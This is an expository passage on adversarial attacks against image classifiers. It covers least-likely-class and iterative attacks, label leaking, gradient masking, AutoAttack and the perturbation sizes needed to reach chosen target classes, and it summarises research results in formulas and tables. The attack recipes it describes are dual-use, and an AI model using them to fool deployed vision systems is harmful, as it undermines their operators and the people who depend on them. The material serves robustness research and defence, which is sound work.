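After being photographed, most of the least-likely-class images made with a budget of 16 regained their correct label. At a budget of 4, photography removed nearly all of the attack's effect, and the network classified 75.8% of the photographed adversarial images correctly, compared with 76.8% of the photographed originals. For the other two attacks, perturbations survived photography better with each increase in budget.

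Kurakin and colleagues explain the ranking by noting that the iterative methods make subtler changes than the fast gradient sign method, and that printing and photographing blur the exact pixel values these changes depend on. The second test fits this explanation. Confident errors were harder to undo for the fast gradient sign method, as one would expect, but easier to undo for both iterative methods at a budget of 16. This suggests that the iterative attacks reach high confidence by fine-tuning many pixel values together.

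This explains why iterative attacks did worse than the one-step attack, but not why the least-likely-class method did so much worse than the basic one. Both took the same number of steps of the same size, within the same perturbation limit. The worked example suggests another reason. Suppose the camera halves every change. The least-likely-class perturbation shrinks to $a = 2$ and $b = -0.5$, and the logits become 4.65 for "husky", 4.35 for "malamute" and 1.8 for "aeroplane", so the correct label returns. The basic perturbation shrinks to $a = 2$ and $b = -2$, and "malamute" still leads "husky" by 5.1 to 3.9. The basic attack uses its whole perturbation to lower the true class's score, while the least-likely-class attack uses much of its perturbation to raise the score of a distant target, so when the target's score drops, the true class may have the highest remaining score.

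The two kinds of perturbation may also have differed in L2 size, which Kurakin and colleagues did not report. Each destruction rate for randomly chosen images at a budget of 16 comes from only about 50 to 80 pictures, all with one printer, one phone and one network. But a larger test that simulated changes to 1,000 images gave the same ranking. Altering the brightness or contrast restored the correct classification for fewer than 5% of the images from the other two attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class images. Blur, noise and JPEG compression restored it for as many as 80% to 90% of the images from the iterative methods.

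Least-likely-class perturbations also transfer badly to other networks. In the second paper, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial images on one Inception v3 network, kept those that fooled it, and tested them on another that differed only in its random starting weights and the order of its training images. At a budget of 16, the second network misclassified 56% of the images from the fast gradient sign method, 46% from the basic iterative method and 13% from the least-likely-class method. The least-likely-class method was therefore the worst choice for an attacker without full access to the target network, although it did best with full access. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks produce perturbations that are too specific to one network's weights. A larger budget increased transfer for all three attacks.

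### The one-step version and label leaking

The second paper was mainly about defence. Adversarial training adds adversarial images, with their correct labels, to a network's training data. Because the network keeps changing as it learns, a researcher has to make new adversarial images at every training step, and an attack that needs 20 gradients per image makes this very slow. Kurakin and colleagues therefore used the one-step version:

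$$x' = x - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{LL})\big)$$

In each batch of 32 training images, 16 were replaced with adversarial versions. A new ε between 0 and 16 was drawn for every image, because networks trained with a single ε became robust only to that value. The training raised accuracy on one-step least-likely-class images at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%.

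The fast gradient sign method would have been the obvious choice for this, but a network trained and tested on its images classified 87.0% of them correctly at a budget of 16, compared with 76.6% of the unaltered images. The attack seemed to help the network, an effect Kurakin and colleagues called "label leaking". They count a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial image made using the true label but misclassifies the version made without it.

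The leak arises because the attacker computes the perturbation from the true label in a single, predictable step. The network can learn to recognise the resulting pattern and infer the label from it instead of from the picture. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) describes this as a shortcut. The leak disappeared when the attack did not use the true label. For example, a network trained and tested on one-step least-likely-class images scored 72.0% on them and 77.3% on unaltered ones. The leak also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their patterns are harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues advised against using the fast gradient sign method with the true label to test robustness.

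The fix did not require the least-likely class. In tests with the fast gradient sign method at a budget of 16, training with a random target class gave 72.5% accuracy, about the same as the 72.2% from training with the least-likely class. Training against the network's own predicted class also avoided using the true label, but it gave only 40.0%, barely above the 36.7% of a network with no adversarial training.

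One-step training also failed to protect the network from the iterative version of the same attack. At a budget of 16, the trained network classified 1.5% of the iterative least-likely-class images correctly, and the network without this training classified 0.7% correctly. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, traced the failure to gradient masking. A network can lower its training loss by becoming robust, but it can also do so by bending its loss surface so sharply around each image that a single gradient points in a useless direction. This weakens the one-step attack without removing the errors nearby.

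To show this, Tramèr and colleagues first moved each image a random step of half the budget, away from the sharply curved region, and then used the other half for the one-step attack. The adversarially trained network's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%, while an ordinary Inception v3's rose only from 69.6% to 80.0%. On the adversarially trained network, a random step followed by a gradient step also caused more errors than two gradient steps (58.3%), so a random first step worked better than one that followed the network's own gradient. Perturbations computed on other, undefended networks also caused more errors on it than the direct one-step attack did.

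Tramèr and colleagues proposed generating some of the attacks used in training on other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network being trained cannot distort. For Inception v3, this reduced the highest error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to 34.0%. It did not protect the network from iterative attacks by someone with full access to it.

### Attacks that replaced it

Researchers used the one-step version for training longer than they used the iterative version for testing. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* kept the one-step approach but replaced the least-likely class with the most confusing one. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (2024) still trained its networks on one-step least-likely-class images, with a random starting point. One-step training remains fragile, and *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep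 Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one such method, also with a random start, had 43.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255 and 0% at 12/255.

Projected gradient descent became the main attack for testing robustness. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) notes that Madry and colleagues pointed out that its L∞ version is equivalent to the basic iterative method. Projected gradient descent can also start from a random point within the perturbation budget. By 2020, Croce and Hein called it the most popular attack for testers with full access to a network, but they faulted its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss, both of which the 2016 methods already used.

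Their replacement starts with a step of twice the budget and halves it when progress stalls. It also uses a different loss. For a true class $y$ and a target $t$, the attacker maximises

$$-\frac{z_y - z_t}{z_{\pi_1} - (z_{\pi_3} + z_{\pi_4})/2}$$

where $z_{\pi_1}$ is the highest logit, $z_{\pi_3}$ the third highest and $z_{\pi_4}$ the fourth highest. The numerator sets the target directly against the true class. The denominator cancels out the scale of the logits, so a network cannot hide its gradient merely by multiplying all its logits by a large number.

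This attack is part of AutoAttack, the standard bundle described earlier. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended networks. In all cases but one, they found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported, using a version that needs slightly more computation. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are targeted, and each tries nine classes per image. On CIFAR-10, that covers every wrong class, including the least likely one. But any wrong answer counts as a success, so the targets serve only to search in several directions.

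Other attacks have replaced the least-likely-class attack in its remaining uses. The review by Wiyatno and colleagues lists a version of the basic iterative method with momentum, which transfers better to other models, and expectation over transformation, which suits physical objects because the attacker optimises the perturbation over many simulated views. An attacker who wants to cause a particular wrong classification with the smallest possible perturbation can use the attacks of Carlini and Wagner. On the hardest of 100 targets, their L∞ attack succeeded every time with an average perturbation of 0.01, a third of what the iterated sign method needed.

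## How much larger must a perturbation be to reach a chosen class?

The third step of the argument is that forcing a chosen wrong answer takes a larger perturbation than forcing just any wrong answer. Logic alone establishes that it can't take a smaller one. How much larger the perturbation must be, and whether the least-likely class requires the largest perturbation, depend on the classifier.

### Why no target can cost less

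Take an image $x$ that a classifier $f$ correctly assigns to its source class $s$. For every other class $t$, let $D_t(x)$ be the size of the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier answer $t$:

$$D_t(x) = \min\{\lVert \delta \rVert : f(x+\delta) = t\}$$

An untargeted attack succeeds if $f(x+\delta)$ is any class other than $s$. Every perturbation that achieves this leads to some particular class $t$, so it is at least as large as $D_t(x)$ for that class. The minimum untargeted perturbation is therefore

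$$D(x) = \min_{t \neq s} D_t(x)$$

and no single $D_t(x)$ can be smaller. The proof works for any norm and any classifier. It also shows that one target never costs anything extra, namely the class that the smallest untargeted perturbation happens to reach. The price of a targeted attack depends entirely on which class the attacker wants.

### What sets the price in a linear classifier

In a linear classifier, each class has a weight vector $w_i$ and a constant $b_i$, called its bias, and its logit is $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$. A perturbation $\delta$ raises the target's logit relative to the source's by $(w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta$. To bring the two classes level, this has to equal the gap $z_s - z_t$. The product of two vectors is never more than the product of their lengths, which gives the distance formula from the first section:

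$$z_s - z_t = (w_t - w_s)\cdot\delta \;\leq\; \lVert w_t - w_s \rVert_2 \, \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \qquad\text{and hence}\qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \geq \frac{z_s - z_t}{\lVert w_s - w_t \rVert_2}$$

The attacker reaches this minimum by moving the image straight along $w_t - w_s$. DeepFool, described earlier, uses this calculation at every step.

Suppose an image has two values, each measured as a change from the unaltered image, so the unaltered image is at the origin. A linear classifier correctly labels it a dog.

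| Class | Weights | Bias (logit at the origin) | Probability | L2 distance to a tie with "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (0, 0) | 10 | 88.1% | – |
| Wolf | (1, 0) | 8 | 11.9% | 2 / 1 = 2 |
| Truck | (0, 2) | 1 | 0.011% | 9 / 2 = 4.5 |
| Aeroplane | (0, −4) | 0 | 0.004% | 10 / 4 = 2.5 |

At each of the three ties, "dog" and the target both score 10 and the other classes score less, so an image moved just past the tie is classified as the target. The nearest error is "wolf", at a distance of 2. "Aeroplane" is the least-likely class, but it is only a quarter farther away than "wolf", because its logit rises by 4 for every unit the image moves. "Truck" is slightly more likely than "aeroplane" but nearly twice as far away.

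A class can be impossible to reach even if it is likely. If we add a fifth class, "fox", with weights (0.5, 0) and a bias of 8.5, it becomes the most likely wrong answer, and the formula gives a distance of 3 to the point where it ties with "dog". But the fox logit is always 0.5 below the average of the dog and wolf logits, so at least one of those two is always higher. The pairwise formula therefore gives only a lower limit on the perturbation size needed to reach a target class.

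The order of the targets by distance can also change with the norm. For L∞, the logit gap is divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of their Euclidean length. If two targets both trail the source class by 12 logits, and their weights differ from the source's by (3, 0) and (2, 2), the first target is closer in L2 (4 versus 4.24), but the second is closer in L∞ (3 versus 4).

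### Why robustness tests try the likeliest wrong classes first

Someone testing a defence needs only one wrong answer per image. The ordering proof shows that targeting the class that needs the smallest perturbation is as good as an untargeted attack, but the tester has to guess which class that is. AutoAttack runs its targeted attacks against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image, which on ImageNet leaves out the other 990. The nine are good candidates because they have the smallest score gaps to close, though the fox example shows that the guess can fail.

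One of Croce and Hein's two reasons for preferring targeted attacks was to reduce computation. AutoAttack includes an attack called FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation. Untargeted FAB needs the gradient of every class's logit at every step, which is too much computation for a thousand classes. Targeted FAB uses only the boundary between the true class and one target class, so the computation per target does not grow with the number of classes.

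The other reason was that targeted attacks caused more errors. Croce and Hein compared targeted and untargeted attacks on defended networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes) and ImageNet. The targeted form of their improved projected gradient descent lowered accuracy more than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 cases, and the targeted form of FAB did so in 29 of 32. On one ImageNet network, accuracy at an L∞ budget of 4/255 was 32.0% under the untargeted attack and 27.7% under the targeted one.

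A targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the smallest untargeted perturbation that exists can't be larger than the smallest targeted one. These results are consistent with that proof because an attack may not find the smallest perturbation. Aiming at nine classes in turn widens the search. The targeted attacks also made nine runs per image and the untargeted ones five, which may explain part of the advantage. On MNIST, the untargeted versions usually did better.

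### Easy, average and hard targets

Carlini and Wagner made the classic measurements of how large a perturbation must be to reach a target class in 2016. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they attacked each image towards all nine wrong classes and recorded the perturbation size for the easiest class, the hardest and a random one. On ImageNet, they used the 100 random targets per image described earlier. The table gives the averages for their own attacks, with L0 in pixels and the other norms on the 0 to 1 scale. The last column is the ratio of the hardest to the easiest.

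| Dataset | Norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| MNIST | L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ImageNet | L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
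| ImageNet | L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

On ImageNet, the perturbation needed to reach a hard target class is 2.5 to 108 times as large as for an easy one, depending on the norm. The ratio probably varies this much because an attacker limited to few pixels changes the most influential ones first, so each further pixel helps less. Under L∞, one more level of change applies to all 268,203 values at once.

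The ImageNet ratios probably understate the full range, because the easiest of 100 random targets is, on average, only about the tenth easiest of all 999, and the hardest is about the tenth hardest. The CIFAR-10 ratios may overstate the range, because the network was only 80% accurate. Carlini and Wagner point out that an image the network already misclassifies needs no change in the best case, which lowers the average for the easiest target.

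Weaker attacks make hard targets appear to need even larger perturbations. With the iterated sign attack on ImageNet, the hardest target needed an L∞ perturbation 7.5 times as large as the easiest, compared with 2.5 times for Carlini and Wagner's attack. On MNIST, an older L0 attack by Papernot and colleagues changed an average of 20 pixels for the easiest target and 180 for the hardest, a ratio of 9, compared with 3.9 for Carlini and Wagner's. Part of the increase that a study reports may therefore come from an attack that makes larger changes than necessary.

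Carlini and Wagner claim that they can give an ImageNet picture any label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a change of one level out of 255. Their average changes support this only for the easiest target, which took about one level. A random target took about 1.5 levels and the hardest about 2.6.

The ratios rise from MNIST to CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, but these datasets differ in subject, resolution and number of classes, and the networks differ too. With more classes, the easiest target will tend to be nearer and the hardest farther away, regardless of image size.

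### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, separate resolution from subject matter by shrinking each of three sets of large pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels square. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of vegetable seeds in 15 classes, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 pictures made by ten AI image generators, and the classifier has to identify which generator made each one.

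For each dataset and resolution, the researchers trained MobileNet, EfficientNet, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text. Each came in four versions: one with no defence, one with adversarial training, one that first compressed its input as a JPEG, and one that first removed noise from its input. In total there were 192 networks, each trained and tested at only one resolution.

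The attack used projected gradient descent with very small steps and a perturbation budget large enough not to limit it. It stopped as soon as it succeeded, so the result approximates a minimum perturbation. The researchers recorded the mean squared error at which 90% of the attacks had succeeded. For untargeted attacks on the most robust network at each resolution, this error fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, about 15 on VegSeed and over 20 on ResynthDB as the images grew from 64 to 400 pixels.

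The researchers conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the number of input values grows. The change to each value did shrink, but mean squared error is an average per value, and the largest pictures have 39 times as many values as the smallest. The total perturbation, measured in L2, grew from 2.9 to 4.6 on VegSeed, from 2.0 to 5.2 on Food-30 and from 0.9 to 1.3 on ResynthDB.

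Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues targeted each class in turn, attacking every picture that did not belong to that class and was not already classified as it. They report the perturbation size averaged over all target classes and the size for the hardest class. The table shows both as multiples of the untargeted size, first in mean squared error, the published measure, and then in L2, where each ratio is the square root of the mean squared error ratio.

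| Dataset | Target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 (L2: 1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
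| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

In L2, reaching an average target class took a perturbation 1.5 to 2 times as large as an untargeted attack needed, and reaching the hardest target took one 1.7 to 2.6 times as large. Carlini and Wagner's corresponding ratios on ImageNet were 3.0 and 6.9. Several differences could explain their larger ratios. Their network, Inception v3, had a thousand classes and no defence, while the networks in this table had at most 30 classes and were the most robust of their group. Carlini and Wagner also picked the hardest target separately for each image, whereas this table uses a single hardest class for a whole dataset. Neither study set the target to the class with the lowest probability on each image.

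Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues interpret the table as showing that the relative perturbation size needed to reach a target class mostly falls as resolution rises. They attribute the exceptions, mainly on ResynthDB at 400 pixels, to numerical fluctuations in very small perturbations. Another explanation is that the network changed. The most robust network on ResynthDB was an adversarially trained MobileNet at the two lower resolutions, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256 pixels, and the CLIP classifier with JPEG compression at 400 pixels. On VegSeed, it changed from an EfficientNet to a ResNet-50 after the lowest resolution. Only Food-30 had the same kind of network and defence throughout, an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its average ratio falls with each increase in resolution, which is the study's best evidence for the trend. The ratio for its hardest class falls up to 256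 pixels and then rises slightly.

The researchers also compared every pair of source and target classes and found none that was practically out of reach. They do not publish the figures for individual pairs.

### A theorem on the extra cost

The same paper offers a theorem on why the relative increase in perturbation size needed to reach a chosen class should shrink. It treats an image with $n$ values as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. In 268,203 dimensions, two random points are typically about 211 apart. Yet if a region fills half of the cube, the points farther than $\epsilon$ from it fill at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ of the cube, however large $n$ is. More than 99.9% of the cube therefore lies within a distance of 1.5 of the region.

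A target class usually fills much less than half. Let $V_0$ be its share, and expand its region by a distance $\epsilon_0$ in every direction. If the expanded region still filled less than half of the cube, the remainder would fill more than half, and the whole original region would be farther than $\epsilon_0$ from that remainder. The original region could then fill at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon_0^2}$ of the cube. This is impossible if $e^{-\pi\epsilon_0^2}$ is less than $V_0$, so the expanded region must reach half once

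$$\epsilon_0 > \sqrt{\frac{1}{\pi}\ln\frac{1}{V_0}}$$

The right-hand side is $\sqrt{6.91/3.14}$, or about 1.5, for a target that fills a thousandth of the input space, and only 2.1 for one that fills a millionth.

Expanding by a further $\epsilon$ leaves at most $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ of the cube out of reach. Real images are not spread evenly over the cube, so the theorem needs a limit $U$ on how densely a source class can be packed, relative to an even spread. The share of the class that is more than $\epsilon + \epsilon_0$ from the target is then at most $U e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$. The untargeted version, which Shafahi and colleagues had proved earlier, needs $\epsilon$ alone, apart from a slightly different bound on the share that escapes. The guaranteed cost of a target, in mean squared error, is therefore larger by the factor

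$$\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon_0}{\epsilon}\right)^2$$

If the mean squared error stays fixed while the resolution rises, $\epsilon$ grows with the square root of $n$ and $\epsilon_0$ does not change. For an untargeted mean squared error of 0.0001 and a target class that fills a thousandth of the space, the factor falls from 5.5 at 64 pixels to 1.5 at 400 pixels. It approaches 1 as the resolution rises further.

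The theorem mainly assumes that the share of the cube that each class fills does not shrink towards zero as $n$ grows, and that the density limit $U$ does not grow without bound. The paper's own measurements fit the second assumption poorly. To estimate how tightly a class is packed, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed its pictures in the smallest box they could fit along the main directions in which the pictures vary. For VegSeed at 96 pixels, where $n$ is 27,648, the average class fitted in a box with a volume of about $e^{-2.91n}$. The density is then at least $e^{2.91n}$ times that of an even spread, and the theorem guarantees nothing unless the mean squared error exceeds $2.91/\pi$, or 0.93. For comparison, turning a black picture completely white gives an error of 1, and the perturbations in the experiments typically had errors between a millionth and a ten-thousandth.

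The box volumes are rough estimates. Calculating them takes more pictures than there are dimensions, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals, and they warn that these do not represent the class accurately. But the estimates would have to be wrong by an enormous factor for the guarantee to hold, and the packing became tighter at every higher resolution.

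The paper's argument that a classifier with good accuracy must give every class a fair portion of the cube is also doubtful. If photographs take up a vanishingly small part of the cube, good accuracy on them is very weak evidence of how the classifier divides the rest, nearly all of which looks like static. The classifier might assign almost all of the static to a few classes. If the target class's share were merely small, the result would change little, since $\epsilon_0$ depends on the logarithm of $V_0$. But if that share shrank exponentially with $n$, $\epsilon_0$ would grow as fast as $\epsilon$, and the relative increase in perturbation size needed to reach the target would no longer vanish.

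Even if both assumptions held, the theorem would compare two guaranteed distances. The actual distance to the nearest wrong class may be far below the guaranteed one, so the theorem does not limit the ratio between the real minimum perturbations. In the experiments, the extra L2 distance for an average Food-30 target rose from 1.7 to 2.1, 2.9 and 3.2 as the resolution increased. A fixed extra term like the one in the proof would not produce that rise. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the distribution of images or the design of the networks.

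### Target rank and transfer

Tests of transfer usually fix the perturbation budget, so a harder target means fewer successes instead of a larger change. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) tested this with 1,000 ImageNet-style images and an L∞ budget of 16 out of 255. It ranked the classes by the network's scores on the unaltered image, so the second is the most likely wrong answer and the 1,000th is the least likely. The table gives the share of images that a different network assigned to the target, for attacks using three different losses.

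| Rank of the target class | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Target's logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Success falls with every drop in rank for all three losses. Less likely classes are therefore harder targets on average, although the linear example shows that individual classes can be exceptions. The lowest-ranked classes are especially hard to reach. With the logit loss, success fell by 16 points between the 10th and the 800th class, and by another 12 points over the last 200.

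How much larger the perturbation must be depends heavily on the attack. The gradient of cross-entropy vanishes when the attacker's own network is nearly certain of the target. The attack then stops improving, even if the perturbation is not yet strong enough to make a different network predict the target. The loss $-z_t$ uses only the target's logit, and its gradient with respect to that logit is constant. Po+Trip, an earlier remedy, makes the gradient grow as the attack goes on. Cross-entropy did best when the target was the most likely wrong class, but when the target was the least likely class, it succeeded less than half as often as the logit loss.

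Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier researchers had stopped too soon, typically after no more than 20 steps, which is enough for an untargeted attack. The logit attack, run on ResNet-50 and tested on DenseNet-121, succeeded on 29.3% of images after 20 steps and 72.5% after 300. The targets were those supplied with the dataset. Kurakin and colleagues also used 20 steps at this budget, which may partly explain why their least-likely-class images transferred so badly.

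A larger perturbation budget helps, as it did for Kurakin and colleagues. In another test, against DenseNet-121, halving the budget from 16 to 8 cut the logit attack's success rate from 75.9% to 44.5%. When the attacker built the perturbation on four versions of ResNet together, the success rate fell only from 99.4% to 92.6%. An attacker with several good substitute networks can therefore reach a chosen class with a smaller perturbation.

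Commercial systems are harder to push towards a chosen class. Zhao and colleagues made targeted perturbations on four types of network and submitted 100 images to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. The true label disappeared from the service's list of confident answers for 51% of the images, but the target label appeared for only 18%. Later methods have made targeted attacks transfer better between research networks. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) fine-tuned the perturbations and raised the success rate of a cross-entropy attack with random targets from 11.3% to 50.3% in one pairing of networks. Against Inception v3, the same method reached only 13.6% and 16.2% from the two source networks tested.

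### When the extra size becomes visible

Suppose that people notice a certain kind of change at size $r$, that the nearest wrong class needs a perturbation of size $u$, and that the chosen target needs one $k$ times as large. The choice of target turns an unnoticed change into a noticeable one only if

$$u < r \leq ku$$

If $ku$ is below $r$, people miss the change for either goal. If $u$ is already above $r$, they notice it for either goal.

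For an undefended network on photographs, even the perturbation needed to reach a hard target class seems too small for most people to notice. Carlini and Wagner's average L2 sizes on ImageNet, converted to the 0 to 255 scale, are about 82 for the easiest of the 100 targets, 245 for a random one and 566 for the hardest. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, people called 8% of pairs different at an L2 limit of 600, compared with 4.1% of identical pairs. Some images needed perturbations larger than the average, and the two studies used different photographs, but the sevenfold increase in size from the easiest target to the hardest appears to make little difference to what most viewers would see.

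The networks in the 2026 study cover all three cases. The table converts its figures to root-mean-square changes, in levels out of 255.

| Dataset and resolution | Any wrong class | Average target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 64 pixels | 6.6 | 12.9 | 16.5 |
| VegSeed, 400 pixels | 1.7 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| Food-30, 64 pixels | 4.5 | 8.5 | 10.6 |
| Food-30, 400 pixels | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
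| ResynthDB, 64 pixels | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| ResynthDB, 400 pixels | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The median participant in the study by Sen and colleagues noticed the projected gradient descent pattern on the macaw at about 2 levels. If that threshold applied here, the choice of target would not affect whether the median participant noticed the perturbation for ResynthDB at 400 pixels, where every figure is below 2, or for the three datasets at 64 pixels, where every figure is above it. It would matter for VegSeed and Food-30 at 400 pixels, where an attack that accepts any wrong class needs slightly less than 2 levels and one aimed at an average target needs more. This comparison is rough, because the threshold comes from one photograph of a different size, which participants could switch back and forth with the original, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not show their images to any viewers.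 Their figures are also the sizes at which 90% of attacks succeed, so most images need less.

Carlini and Wagner showed a perturbed handwritten digit for every combination of source and target digit. They judged almost all of the L2 perturbations to be invisible. One of the few exceptions was a 7 that the network classified as a 6, which was also the most visible case under L∞.

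## Does the size needed measure semantic distance between classes?

The last step of the four-step argument treats perturbation size as a measure of how far apart in meaning the network places two classes. People find a husky more like a malamute than like an aeroplane. If a network has learned what these things are, it should keep unlike classes farther apart, and an attacker should have to change a husky photograph more to reach "aeroplane" than to reach "malamute". *Can Intelligent Hyperparameter Selection Improve Resistance to Adversarial Examples?* (2019) comes close to this view. It averages the L2 sizes of Carlini and Wagner's perturbations for each combination of source and target class, and takes the result to be "the true distance between a class pair".

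### Distance in meaning, in features and in pixels

Two classes can be far apart in three ways. People may judge them very different, the network may rely on different internal features for them and rarely confuse the two, or an image of one class may need a large pixel change to cross the decision boundary into the other. An attack measures only the pixel distance, so the argument that perturbation size measures semantic distance works only if pixel distance rises and falls with the other two.

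Researchers usually take distance in meaning from WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts built for the study of language. The simplest measure counts the links $d$ on the shortest path between two concepts, often converted to a similarity of $1/(d+1)$. Wu–Palmer similarity also takes account of how specific the concepts are. If $c$ is the most specific concept that covers both $a$ and $b$, their similarity is

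$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{depth}(c)}{\mathrm{depth}(a)+\mathrm{depth}(b)}$$

Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010), in *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, measured semantic distance by the height of $c$, the number of links down to its most distant descendant. By that measure, a sailboat is 6 away from every aircraft. They point out that some distances in WordNet are odd. For example, tuna the food and tuna the fish are far apart because they sit in different branches.

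For distance inside the network, Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, looked at the last layer. This layer has one weight vector $w_i$ for each class and multiplies it by the image's features $h$ to get the class's logit. They defined the visual similarity of two classes as the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors:

$$\mathrm{Vis}(i,j) = \frac{w_i \cdot w_j}{\lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert w_j \rVert}$$

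A high cosine between two classes' weight vectors does not by itself make the classes close. Applied to features instead of pixels, the earlier distance formula gives $(z_s - z_t)/\lVert w_s - w_t \rVert$ as the size of the change that makes the logits of source $s$ and target $t$ equal. If $w_s$ and $w_t$ have length 1, the denominator is 1.22 when their cosine is 0.25 and 1.41 when it is 0. For the same logit gap, the more similar class is therefore about 15% farther away. It is closer only if its logit gap is small enough to offset this.

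Going from features to pixels brings in another factor. To a first approximation, the smallest L2 change to the image is

$$\frac{z_s - z_t}{\lVert \nabla_x (z_s - z_t) \rVert_2}$$

The denominator is the rate at which pixel changes can close the gap. If two targets have logits equally far below the source's, but pixel changes can close one gap four times as fast, that target needs a quarter of the perturbation. This rate is also why the least likely class in the earlier linear example was only slightly farther away than the most likely wrong one.

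### Where ordinary errors and cheap attacks end up

Classifiers' mistakes on unaltered images largely follow meaning. Deng and colleagues trained classifiers on 7,404 ImageNet classes and counted how often they mislabelled images of one class as another. When the classes were arranged in WordNet's order, the errors fell roughly into blocks of related classes. The two largest blocks were animals and artefacts, with smaller blocks inside them. The classifiers were also less accurate when the classes were closely related. Their accuracy on 200 randomly chosen classes was more than three times their accuracy on 134 kinds of fungus.

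These classifiers predate the use of deep networks on ImageNet, and the best of them was right only about a third of the time on the 200 random classes. The blocks were also noisy, with fainter stripes where WordNet's order did not match the errors.

Adversarial examples for deep networks show a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) used 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly. They made perturbations on one network, using projected gradient descent or an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and tested them on the others. Each attack aimed at one chosen wrong class, but such perturbations rarely produce the target class on a second network, so the target largely didn't determine which wrong class the second network predicted.

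Of the 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled another network, 71% were classified as one of the four wrong classes that had ranked highest for the unaltered photograph. A wrong class picked at random would be one of those four 0.4% of the time. The next table compares how often the predicted wrong class and a random wrong class belonged to the same WordNet group as the true class.

| Group | Classes in the group | Wrong class in the same group | Random wrong class |
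|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs and other canines | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primates | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Hoofed mammals | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Cats and other felines | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Crustaceans | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Large groups have high rates partly because they contain more classes, but small groups also have rates far above chance. Ozbulak and colleagues found the tendency weaker for artefacts than for living things. They conclude that many apparent successes on ImageNet are plausible mistakes.

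An attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary yields a label even closer to the source class. Mopuri and colleagues ran seven attacks on four networks, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. DeepFool, which works this way, almost always just swapped the network's top two predictions, and it never pushed the true class below third place.

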